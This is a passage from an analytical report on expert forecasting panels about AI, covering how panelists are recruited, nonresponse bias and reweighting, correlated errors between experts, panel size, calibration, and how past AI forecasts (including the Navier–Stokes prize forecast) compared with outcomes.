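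The evidence is poor so far for the argument, which defenders of the panel might make, that answers to near-term questions show whom to trust on longer-term ones. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy records for 832 of their public participants, based on 24 short-range questions about things like share prices and the weather. They compared the more accurate half with the less accurate half on 68 forecasts about AI. On half the forecasts the two groups didn't differ significantly, on 28% the more accurate group expected less progress, and on 22% it expected more. In an earlier tournament, on which LEAP's organisers partly modelled the panel, there was no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their long-term beliefs.

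Neither result is conclusive for LEAP's experts. Skill at guessing the temperature in May may have little to do with skill at forecasting AI, and the panel's own questions are much closer to AI. The organisers also plan to look for near-term questions on which rival schools of thought give very different forecasts, so that events by 2030 would favour one school over another. That seems a better use of the panel than ranking individuals, because a core group could then follow a few warning signs.

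Panels also lose members. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, then by 4% from the second to the third. The 23% figure looks too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) counts 277 expert respondents, so a 23% fall would mean that about 360 experts completed the first wave, but only 339 had completed any of the first three. If 277 is right, the fall was at most 18%. The two sources may treat late or excluded responses differently.

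By spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both the first and the eighth waves. Since 399 had completed at least one of the first three, LEAP had kept at least 66% of its original respondents for about nine months. That is respectable for busy people, though payment presumably helped. It is also better than the European Policy Delphi, where 12 of 22 first-round respondents returned within weeks.

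Dropouts probably don't explain the rise in expected impact, because the institute compared the same people's answers. If a third of the experts left and the rest raised their answers by 0.20 of a level, those who left would have had to lower theirs by about 0.40 to cancel the rise. The experts who stay may still become less typical of their profession, because they read the same background material every month and can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the shared material could make forecasts less independent. Inviting a new group of experts each year to answer the repeated questions would show whether time on the panel had changed its members' views.

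The institute has since tried using AI models, which don't get tired, as forecasters. In September 2026 it launched a dashboard on which several leading models estimate catastrophic risks every week, searching the web and giving short reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) calls this a supplement to asking people, and notes that the best models now approach superforecasters' accuracy on a test of forecasting skill. A core group could use such a dashboard to decide when to put a question to its human panel again. Even if the models' forecasts prove accurate, they won't show a government what outside experts believe. The dashboard will also have turnover if the institute replaces older models with better ones.

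## Who is invited and who replies

There is no register of AI experts like the ones governments have for licensed doctors, so the organisers of an AI survey have to draw up their own list of people to ask, and most of those people usually don't answer. Sceptics therefore doubt that a survey of thousands represents "experts" any better than a dozen careful interviews. Defenders reply that other people can at least inspect a survey's list, whereas a core group tends to interview people its members already know. The strength of each argument depends on how the organisers built the list and who didn't reply.

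### How organisers build their lists

A survey's sampling frame is the list of people it draws its invitations from. Grace and colleagues built theirs by collecting the names of about 21,800 people who had published in six AI conferences and journals in 2022. They found email addresses for 92% of them and wrote to every address. This rule is easy to check and leaves little room for favouritism, but it misses most economists, regulators and campaigners, along with engineers who build AI systems and don't publish.

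A list based on citations has a different gap, because it favours researchers with long careers. For LEAP, Murphy and colleagues therefore added 100 early- and mid-career authors to the 200 most-cited authors in a database of AI papers, along with lead authors of papers that reviewers at two leading conferences had rated highly. Their search topics included machine learning for earthquake warnings and for finding minerals, but none was about AI ethics. Researchers in that field had to get in some other way, such as through LEAP's list of think tanks, from which the organisers randomly chose up to five research staff per institution or programme.

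The organisers looked for company staff by job role, seeking core contributors to leading AI models and technical staff at well-funded AI companies. This works only when companies reveal who does what. The organisers wanted 550 people from the well-funded companies but could identify only 370, and the business database they used had no contact details for ten of the top 30 companies.

Organisers can also ask participants for names. People tend to suggest colleagues who think as they do, so LEAP's form had each participant name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. A core group could do the same at no cost.

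Saeri and colleagues recruited experts for their Delphi study through four channels: a database of names from conferences, publications and referrals; nominations by participants; a public self-nomination form; and outreach through professional networks. Anyone who came forward needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. An open form can reach people the team has never heard of, who may raise considerations that others missed. It also attracts people who already care about the subject, and the team warns that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than the rest of the field.

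The database and the nominations led to 826 invitations, and 163 of the people invited completed the survey. The panel had 272 members, so about 109 (40%) presumably came through the public form or the professional networks. Nobody can calculate a response rate for this group. Comparing their ratings with those of the 163 invitees would be a simple test of whether volunteers were more worried.

Who replies also depends on how much the invitation reveals about the topic. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), which is about AI systems that might have experiences of their own, recruited 67 people through groups working on the subject, academic networks and professional contacts. It acknowledges that its sample probably includes too many people who find the idea of such systems plausible or important. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed authors from AI conferences, using an email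 invitation that said only that the survey was related to AI. Of the 582 who answered at least the first question, 502 finished. People who thought the topic was silly couldn't decline the invitation for that reason, though they could still quit when they saw the questions. Hiding the topic is better for learning what AI researchers in general believe, but a core group that wants the best arguments on a subject few people have studied will probably learn more from specialists.

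Different surveys' lists also overlap. Elie Alhajjar co-wrote RAND's study of legal and policy measures, and Mariami Tkeshelashvili led the survey of national security practitioners. Both also co-wrote the 272-expert Delphi study, and many of its co-authors served on its panel. When several surveys agree, a core group may partly be hearing from the same people more than once.

### How many people reply

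These are the response rates for surveys whose organisers counted their invitations:

| Survey | Invitations | Took part | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, AI researchers | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, AI researchers | about 9,400 | 582 | 6% |
| Saeri and colleagues, database and nominations only | 826 | 163 | 20% |
| Murphy and colleagues, computer scientists | 719 | 61 | 8% |
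| Murphy and colleagues, economists | 773 | 66 | 9% |
| Murphy and colleagues, company staff | 1,640 | 57 | 3% |
| Murphy and colleagues, policy specialists | 881 | 96 | 11% |
| Ojanen and colleagues, first round | 203 | 22 | 11% |
| Ojanen and colleagues, second round | 203 | 19 | 9% |
| OECD survey on AI thresholds | 379 | 166 | 44% |
| National security practitioners | 350 | 111 | 32% |

LEAP's four groups total 280 people, but the whole panel has 339. The other 59 may be people whom other participants recommended. LEAP's low response rates are understandable because the organisers asked for a monthly commitment.

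Before their main mailing, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money replied substantially more often, so the researchers made the same offer to everyone and sent several reminders. They argue that their 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size. They cite a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but around 10% could be expected for lists of more than 20,000 people.

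However, even a high response rate doesn't make a survey accurate. The OECD had the highest rate, but it wrote mostly to its own network. A 15% response from a whole field could well be more representative than a 44% response from people who already work with the organiser.

### How nonresponse distorts the results

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who reply differ in their views from people who don't. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 experts, of whom 300 are highly worried about AI. If 30% of the worried experts and 10% of the others reply, the survey gets 90 replies from worried experts and 70 from the rest. Worried experts then make up 56% of the replies (90 of 160), although they are 30% of the list, and a newspaper could report that most experts are highly worried.

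In general, if a share $p$ of the list holds a view, people with that view reply at rate $a$ and everyone else replies at rate $b$, then the share $s$ among the replies satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

The number of invitations doesn't appear in the formula, so inviting 100,000 experts instead of 1,000 would still give the wrong answer of 56%, but with a smaller margin of error.

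The formula also shows how large a difference in reply rates would overturn a finding. In the survey of AI researchers, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. The true figure would be below half only if people with that view were more than 2.3 times as likely to reply as everyone else. In CFR's survey, 54% expected many actors to be able to build the most advanced AI. That would not be a true majority if people with that view were just 1.2 times as likely to reply as everyone else.

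The people who reply to a survey can differ greatly from those invited. Murphy and colleagues checked for ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they will do the most good and whose members often work on AI risk. People with such ties were 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, so they were roughly 2.4 times as likely as others to take part. Staff of leading AI labs were less likely to take part, making up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

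Grace and colleagues looked for similar gaps by comparing public information on 369 people who had replied with 589 who hadn't. Company staff were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, women 66%, people with at least 1,000 citations 69%, and people in Asia 84%. Most of these traits had little connection with people's answers, but region was an exception. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than other respondents for when machines would outperform humans at every task. Their median probability of AI causing human extinction was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in Europe or North America. The shortage of replies from Asia may therefore have made the survey's dates slightly too late and its estimates of risk slightly too low.

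The team also points out that only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. This makes it unlikely that committed activists produced the 70% majority for more safety research. It doesn't prove that the sample was typical, because the figure among those who didn't reply could be far lower.

*Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) warns that its 54 respondents may see a bigger threat than other experts do, because people who were already concerned had more reason to reply. For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people in AI safety and ethics about using human participants in research, and those who agreed to talk were probably keen on such research already. Both samples probably lean towards people who think the topic matters, which may mean more fear about disinformation and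 more enthusiasm for research with human participants.

The most direct check is to go back to people who didn't reply. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried this in a survey more than a decade ago, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). They worried that people who thought human-level AI unlikely, or a confused idea, were ignoring the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI research, told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." They picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three answered. Two expected human-level AI sooner than both the mean and the median of their group, and the third expected it sooner than the mean but later than the median.

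So the new replies gave no sign that sceptics had avoided the survey. However, 25 people still hadn't answered, and anyone who felt as Dreyfus did was probably among them. A core group might do better to phone non-respondents and ask a single question, which even a busy or irritated expert may be willing to answer.

### What reweighting can repair

Organisers often try to correct nonresponse bias by reweighting, which means counting some replies more than others so that the respondents match the sampling frame on known traits. In the example of 1,000 experts, suppose half of each opinion group is under 40, and younger people reply more often than older people with the same views. The table shows what happens when the organiser knows in advance who is worried, and what happens when the organiser knows only people's ages:

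| Group | Invited | Replied | Weight if worry is known | Weight if only age is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried, under 40 | 150 | 54 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Worried, 40 or over | 150 | 36 | 0.53 | 1.25 |
| Not highly worried, under 40 | 350 | 42 | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Not highly worried, 40 or over | 350 | 28 | 1.60 | 1.25 |
| **Worried share** | **30%** | **56%** | **30%** | **56%** |

If people's level of worry is known, weighting each group by its share of the list divided by its share of the replies gives exactly the right result. Weighting by age makes the sample look balanced because younger and older people get equal total weight, but it does not change the error.

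Organisers rarely know people's opinions beforehand, so they look for traits related to those opinions. Suppose 100 of the 300 worried experts had signed a public letter about the dangers of AI. If signers reply as often as other worried people, they make up 10% of the list and 19% of the replies. Weighting signers back to 10% lowers the worried share of replies only from 56% to 52%, because worried experts who didn't sign are still overrepresented among the other replies.

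In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), researchers asked people whether they would join a survey panel that combined humans and AI. Those who said they probably would had a more positive attitude to AI than those who said they probably wouldn't (3.63 against 3.13), but the two groups did not differ in education. Pollsters routinely weight by education, but doing so here would have changed almost nothing.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used better information. The researchers knew the field, publications, citations, academic age and previous engagement with AI of everyone they contacted. Within each field, they estimated each person's chance of replying and gave more weight to the types of people who seldom reply. Someone from a group that replies 5% of the time counts four times as much as someone from one that replies 20% of the time. They capped the largest weights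 so that a few unusual people couldn't dominate the result. Previous engagement with AI is the most useful of the details they had, since it is probably more closely related to a scientist's opinion of AI than citations are.

### What LEAP's reweighting changed

Murphy and colleagues used raking, a standard polling method that adjusts respondents' weights for one trait after another until the weighted sample roughly matches the target on all of them. They weighted by experience, age, gender, continent, education, area of expertise, employment at a leading AI lab and ties to effective altruism. In the first wave, weighting cut the share of respondents with ties to effective altruism from 28% to 12%, slightly below the target of 14%, and raised the share from leading labs from 8% to 16%.

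Weighting the responses typically left the experts' median forecast unchanged in each of the first three waves. The largest change was 0.38 of a standard deviation, or nearly eight percentage points on a question where experts' forecasts had a standard deviation of 20 points. The organisers conclude that their main results don't depend on the weights.

This is reassuring about the results of those three waves, which covered general AI progress, science and the adoption of AI. The ninth wave was about catastrophe, and people with ties to effective altruism may well differ from other experts on that subject even if they forecast work hours much as the others do. The weights also can't correct for differences within a group. If the lab employees who joined LEAP are more cautious than their colleagues, doubling their weight doubles the influence of their caution. As with the signers of the letter,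 matching the sample on a related trait may remove only part of the bias.

The median can also stay the same when the weights shift a good deal, because many people answer with round numbers such as 10% or 20%. Comparing the weighted and unweighted shares of experts who answer above some threshold would be a more sensitive test.

### Who should count as an expert

Reweighting can at best make the respondents resemble the invitation list, and someone still has to decide who belongs on that list. LEAP gives computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists a quarter of the weight each, although more than a third of its respondents are policy specialists. No measurement could show that these equal weights are right. The organisers also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, but left out those who didn't fit any of the four groups.

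Grace and colleagues argue for surveying technical researchers because they know the technology and have watched it develop. They concede that these researchers have no special skill at forecasting and may know little about the non-technical forces that affect AI. The researchers' technical knowledge is a good reason to ask them what AI systems will be able to do, but a weaker reason to ask what will happen to wages.

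Social scientists are better qualified to answer questions like whether a company will replace its staff with an AI system. The answer depends on costs, laws and habits, which economists study, as well as on what the system can do. Even if economists' forecasts resemble those of computer scientists, as in LEAP, a core group would want to know the economists' reasons when deciding what to do about unemployment.

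One member of the OECD's group particularly wanted to hear from civil society organisations, which often deal directly with people whom AI has harmed. A panellist in the study by Saeri and colleagues observed that a biased system may be a serious problem for the bank that uses it, but a worse one for the person denied a loan. An adviser who helps rejected applicants may know more about this than most computer scientists, yet might not have met the study's entry requirements. The usual objection to including campaigners is that they have a cause to promote. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may have had greater faith in regulation because it included so many academics, policymakers and civil society staff. They deliberately recruited from different sectors, but got only two replies from industry in the first round and one in the second.

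Almost all of these samples include few people from outside Europe and North America. They make up 9% of the respondents in *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation*, or about five people. In the 272-expert Delphi study, 79% of those who gave a region were from Europe or North America. Seventeen were from Asia, three from Latin America and the Caribbean, and two from Africa. Reweighting can do little with so few people. For Africa to make up 15% of that panel, each of the two African respondents would have to count as about 16 people.

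The argument for including more experts from underrepresented regions is that AI will affect places differently. One panellist expected the harms of AI's unequal performance to fall hardest on speakers of languages with few digital resources and on countries with limited digital infrastructure. It is also reasonable to want forecasts of what AI can do from people close to the leading developers. Several of those developers are Chinese, which is another reason to include more experts from Asia.

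Staff at AI companies are the most disputed group. They can see models that nobody outside their company has used, and they know what their employers plan to build next. They may also own shares whose value depends on how governments regulate AI. Leaving them out would avoid the conflict of interest but lose their knowledge, and surveys already include too few of them. In the 272-expert study, only nine of the 227 people who named their type of employer worked for a frontier AI company.

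It makes more sense to invite company staff and publish their answers separately, as the OECD's threshold survey did for the private sector. Readers can then discount their views on regulation without ignoring their views on technology. This still won't capture everything they know. Murphy and colleagues mention that several panellists skip questions on which they have inside information, so LEAP may lose some of its best-informed answers.

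## Whether more experts give more accurate forecasts

Averaging many forecasts helps because some experts guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel, but it doesn't remove errors the experts share. A survey of 1,000 people can therefore be far more accurate than a core group of 65, or hardly more accurate, depending on how much of the experts' error is shared.

### The error of an average

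Suppose $n$ experts forecast a quantity whose true value is $T$, and expert $i$ answers $T+b+e_i$. The bias $b$ is the same for every expert on every question. The remaining error $e_i$ averages zero over many questions and has variance $s^2$, and any two experts' errors have a correlation of $r$. The panel's average misses the truth by $b$ plus the average of the $e_i$. Squaring that average gives $n$ terms of size $s^2$, one per expert, and $n(n-1)$ terms of size $rs^2$, one per ordered pair of experts. The mean squared error is therefore

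$$b^2+\frac{ns^2+n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2}=b^2+s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

The first term, $b^2$, comes from erring in the same direction on question after question, as when experts habitually underestimate AI. The second, $s^2r$, comes from mistakes that vary between questions but that experts share, for instance because they all trusted the same faulty statistic. Only the last term, $s^2(1-r)/n$, shrinks as the panel grows. It comes from mistakes each expert makes independently. Averaging ten experts' forecasts removes 90% of this error, and averaging 65 removes 98.5%.

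Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the same idea as an equivalent number of independent experts. A panel of $n$ people whose errors have pairwise correlation $r$ is worth only $n/[1+(n-1)r]$ people with independent errors. That number never exceeds $1/r$, however large the panel. They describe the upper limits as "remarkably low".

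The table uses $r=0.3$ and no bias. In the last row, 65 experts from a second community join the first 65. Individually, the newcomers are as accurate as the first group, and their errors correlate at 0.3 with one another but at only 0.1 with the first group's.

| Panel | Mean squared error, as a share of one expert's | Equivalent number of independent experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 expert | 100% | 1 |
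| 10 similar experts | 37.0% | 2.7 |
| 65 similar experts | 31.1% | 3.2 |
| 1,000 similar experts | 30.1% | 3.3 |
| 65 experts from each of two communities | 20.5% | 4.9 |

Adding 935 similar experts to a group of 65 cuts the error by about 3%, while adding 65 experts from the other community cuts it by about 34%.

The result depends heavily on $r$. If experts' errors were independent, going from 65 experts to 1,000 would cut the error by more than 93%, and with a correlation of 0.05 the cut would still be 21%. But correlations that low seem to be rare. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists average correlations of 0.60 among staff forecasting *Time* magazine's advertising pages, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. Some of this agreement may be harmless, since two good forecasters will often agree because they are both right.

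*Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) comes closer to measuring $r$ because it compares experts' answers with the true values. For each quantity, Cooke recorded the percentile of each expert's probability distribution at which the true value fell. Across 40 technical panels, the correlation between experts on this measure averaged 0.39. At that level, even an unlimited number of experts would be worth fewer than three independent ones. None of this measures $r$ for AI forecasts, but 0.3 looks like a reasonable guess, though it may be too low.

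### Whom to add

A core group that wants better forecasts should look first for people who make different mistakes. According to Broomell and Budescu, the decision researcher Robin Hogarth showed in 1978 that adding experts who lower the panel's average correlation can help more than adding those with the best individual records. In the example above, even if the second community's members typically had squared errors twice as large as the first's, giving the two groups equal weight would still cut the panel's error by about 2%. That is most of what the core group would gain from adding 935 more people like its own members.

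The number of newcomers matters less than how much weight they get. If only ten people join from the second community and everyone counts equally, the error falls by 15%. If the ten together get half the weight, it falls by 29%. A core group could therefore report each community's average separately before combining them, so that the larger group doesn't dominate the combined forecast.

It is hard to find a community whose errors are different. Job titles are a poor guide. LEAP's four professional groups gave similar forecasts, so the members of a panel that looks varied may still make much the same mistake. Broomell and Budescu argue that experts' judgments correlate largely because the pieces of evidence they use are correlated. If every public measure of AI progress rises at once, two people who follow different measures will still tend to make similar errors.

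Once enough questions have known answers, organisers can estimate how correlated the experts' errors are by checking whether experts tend to miss in the same direction. Until then, it is sensible to recruit people who use different evidence or methods, such as someone who studies how slowly firms adopted earlier technologies and someone who extrapolates test scores.

Surveying more experts does not remove the bias, $b$. If the bias is half as large as $s$, going from 65 to 1,000 similar experts cuts the total error by less than 2%. Adding a second community reduces the bias only if its forecasts are less biased or biased in the opposite direction. Otherwise, organisers have to use past results to find out which direction a panel tends to be wrong in, and then correct for it.

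### Panel size in real expert studies

In Cooke's data, the average of the experts' best guesses was no more accurate for larger panels than for smaller ones, and if anything slightly less so. Cooke's advice is to "look for better experts not bigger crowds". The data cover 40 panels with 698 members, who made 10,189 forecasts of 586 quantities with known values. Cooke measured the error in each average as a percentage of the true value.

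This doesn't show that adding an expert makes a panel less accurate. The panels covered different subjects, and organisers may have recruited more people for harder ones. Also, the percentage error of the average guess can't be larger than the average percentage error of the individual guesses.

The data do show a weakness in the formula, which assumes that errors have a stable variance. Some experts' guesses were wrong by such huge factors that the average error kept growing as Cooke added more forecasts. One averaged forecast missed by eight orders of magnitude. If nine people say 10 and the tenth says 10 million, the average is about a million. Forecasts of dates, company revenue or computing power can go this wrong, but probabilities can't because they must fall between 0 and 100%.

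Changing how the answers are combined helps much more in such cases. Across 49 panels, the average of the experts' best guesses was off by about 1,470 times the true value, largely because of a few huge misses. When analysts instead combined the experts' probability distributions with equal weights and took the median, the typical miss fell to 3.8 times the true value. Weighting the experts by performance reduced it to 2.2 times. A core group asking about quantities that could vary a thousandfold should ask for ranges and use medians before it pays for more respondents.

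### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives the best evidence on how experts' AI forecasts compare with events. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered up to 172 questions, and 38 of these had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened on four tests of AI:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
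|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four. Adding a thousand more superforecasters who thought the same way would have produced the same low forecasts with more confidence. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so anyone who misjudged that trend would have been wrong each time, and the results do not count as four separate tests.

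The groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, by a factor of at least 30. A core group therefore can't correct its forecasts by assuming that experts are always too cautious about new technology. It has to base any correction on past forecasting errors in the same field, and perhaps only on those from recent years.

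Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, although the experts were clearly more accurate on AI. The overall gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Who is in the crowd still matters, since educated members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

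In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which supports averaging. On a bell curve, that is like moving from the middle of the field to the top sixth. However, this result compares a group with one person. By the formula, a core group of 65 would already have nearly all of the gain available from averaging the forecasts of people like its members.

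Two very simple rules were harder to beat. One predicted no change, and the other predicted that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median forecast may have beaten the first but did not beat the second. The choice of questions favored the rules somewhat, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Even so, a trend line takes almost no work to draw, and a core group should put one next to any panel's forecast and ask the experts to explain the difference.

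The first 38 results showed no link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and includes one on which experts and superforecasters disagree: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

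The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a newer survey for 2025, recruiting people mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 respondents. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was far from a typical sample of the field.

| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
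|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
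| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of test scores were good, and much better than those in the 2022 tournament. The shorter horizon, the respondents' belief in fast progress, or three more years of data may explain this. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. A sample can evidently be unrepresentative of its profession and still forecast well, which is one reason to treat opinion surveys and forecasting exercises separately.

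The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the respondents were more bullish about AI than nearly anyone. Part of the cause was that the survey gave all respondents an outdated baseline. It stated that revenue was running at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI that was several months old, while the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The old figure accounts for only a small part of the miss, since Epoch AI calculates that someone who started from the right number and expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only $19.2 billion. But adding a thousand respondents to the original 421 would not have corrected this error, because the same figure would have misled them too.

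In a LEAP survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. That result was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two.

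That was already above the public's median and 18 minutes below the experts', with nearly eight months left. The question doesn't resolve until the end of December, so it is too early to score, but the medians would be right only if there were a remarkable slowdown. Despite their proven skill, the superforecasters had an advantage of only six minutes over the experts.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

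In LEAP's second wave, which closed on 15 September 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2040. The median expert gave only 20% for 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports 10% for the end of 2027. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that OpenAI had solved the fluid-flow problem, known as Navier–Stokes, less than a year after the wave closed. The 60% figure makes the panel look fairly prescient, but the forecasts for earlier dates make it look less so.

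Under Murphy and colleagues' rule, the answer is "Yes" only if there is a credible report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI has found a solution or that people have found one with substantial AI help. Help counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original, important and probably impossible to produce without AI.

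The rule doesn't require the prize to be awarded. Panelists who gave low forecasts because of the two-year wait before an award may have misread the rule, or guessed that the Clay institute would stay silent until then. Even if the rule did require an award, a solution from September 2026 would leave enough time for one by the end of 2030.

De Domenico (2026), in *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, objected that news coverage came before official recognition. This has no bearing on the mathematics, but the LEAP question depends on official recognition. The Clay institute published its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) within days. It published a broader *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December, two weeks after the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another prize problem. The forecasting organisers will have to judge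 whether statements like these satisfy their rule.

A dispute over who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes shouldn't affect the answer much. Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on related problems for almost a year. Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that they too had used AI tools extensively.

The timing of official recognition could change the panel's score a great deal. Under LEAP's squared-error scoring, a forecast of 10% for 2027 receives a penalty of 0.81 if the Clay institute's recognition comes in time and 0.01 if it comes a month too late. The date of the solution is a better test of whether experts understood AI, because the mathematics would be the same in either case. By that test, the median expert was badly surprised. One surprise is weak evidence, since one in ten events with a 10% probability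 should happen, but this one fits the pattern of the tournament's four AI results.

A larger panel would have been just as surprised. LEAP's 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public gave broadly similar answers. Just 17 people had answered a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), about when AI would solve a prize problem independently and have the proof published in a journal. They gave a 26.5% chance of this before 2030. The wording differs from LEAP's, but there is no sign that LEAP's far larger panel forecast more accurately.

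A quarter of the experts on the LEAP panel did foresee it, giving it at least a 50% chance of happening by 2030. Experts who gave high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low ones mostly ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

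The median did not show this argument. Somebody reading the reasons behind the forecasts in 2025 would have known which claim to investigate, and could have called a few specialists in fluid equations. Those calls would have been a better use of the next ten conversations than collecting ten more forecasts. It would still be hindsight to say that the core group should have believed the optimists, especially since a different company got there first.

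### Narrow intervals around a panel's average

Large surveys often include a confidence interval around the average answer. The interval shows how much the average might change if the organisers drew another sample of the same kind of expert. It doesn't measure the panel's calibration, which depends on what happens, though readers can easily mistake a narrow interval for a sign of accuracy.

The formula shows how far apart the two can be. A shared mistake moves everybody's answer together, so it doesn't add to the spread between them. The variance that organisers see among the answers is about $s^2(1-r)$, and they calculate the interval from that. Take experts with no bias, a correlation of 0.3 and individual errors with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and assume that errors follow a bell curve:

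| | 65 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence interval around the average | ±4.1 points | ±1.0 point |
| Typical (root mean squared) error of the average | 11.1 points | 11.0 points |
| Chance that the interval contains the true value | 28% | 8% |

The larger survey gives a much narrower interval with almost the same error, so its interval is less likely to contain the truth. The statistics are correct, but the interval is for what this kind of expert believes, not for what will happen. With 1,000 replies, the organisers know those beliefs very precisely, which is useful if they want to report opinion.

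Cooke found that agreement among experts also did not reliably predict how well a panel performed. In panels that were accurate as a whole, experts who agreed with their colleagues were better at giving ranges that contained the true values, but in inaccurate panels they were worse. A core group therefore can't tell from the agreement whether its panel is accurate.

Checking calibration usually takes many outcomes. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% to three increases in the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models, and all three happened. If the three were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see that about 12% of the time, so the result hints at underestimation but is far from enough to establish it. More respondents wouldn't help, because 421 people answering three questions still provide only three outcomes. A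 core group that wants to know how far to trust its panel would learn more from another 50 short-range questions about AI than from another 1,000 experts.

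## What a larger survey costs in time and detail

Fifty more questions would help a core group judge its panel, but every respondent would need time to answer them. An unpaid expert may spend ten minutes on a stranger's questionnaire, and inviting another thousand people doesn't increase the time each person will spend. The organiser can use those ten minutes for dozens of quick ratings or for two questions that people consider carefully.

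The OECD's survey asked its core group for 262 ratings, covering 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. At ten seconds each, the ratings would take about 44 minutes. The median LEAP expert also spent 44 minutes on a survey, but answered only five or six questions, at about eight minutes each. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts wrote over 460,000 words giving their reasons in the first three surveys, or roughly 1,360 words for each of the 339 who took part.

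LEAP pays each participant $2,000 a year for their time. At that rate, paying all 2,778 respondents in the survey of AI researchers would cost about $5.6 million a year.

### Counting the load

Questionnaires grow quickly because each new feature multiplies the others. For each risk in their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to spread points over five levels of harm in two scenarios (10 numbers), rate the vulnerability and responsibility of seven kinds of actor (14), and rate the vulnerability of 14 sectors of the economy (14). That makes 38 numbers per risk and 912 for all 24 risks. At ten seconds each, the full set would take about two and a half hours, not counting time to write down reasons.

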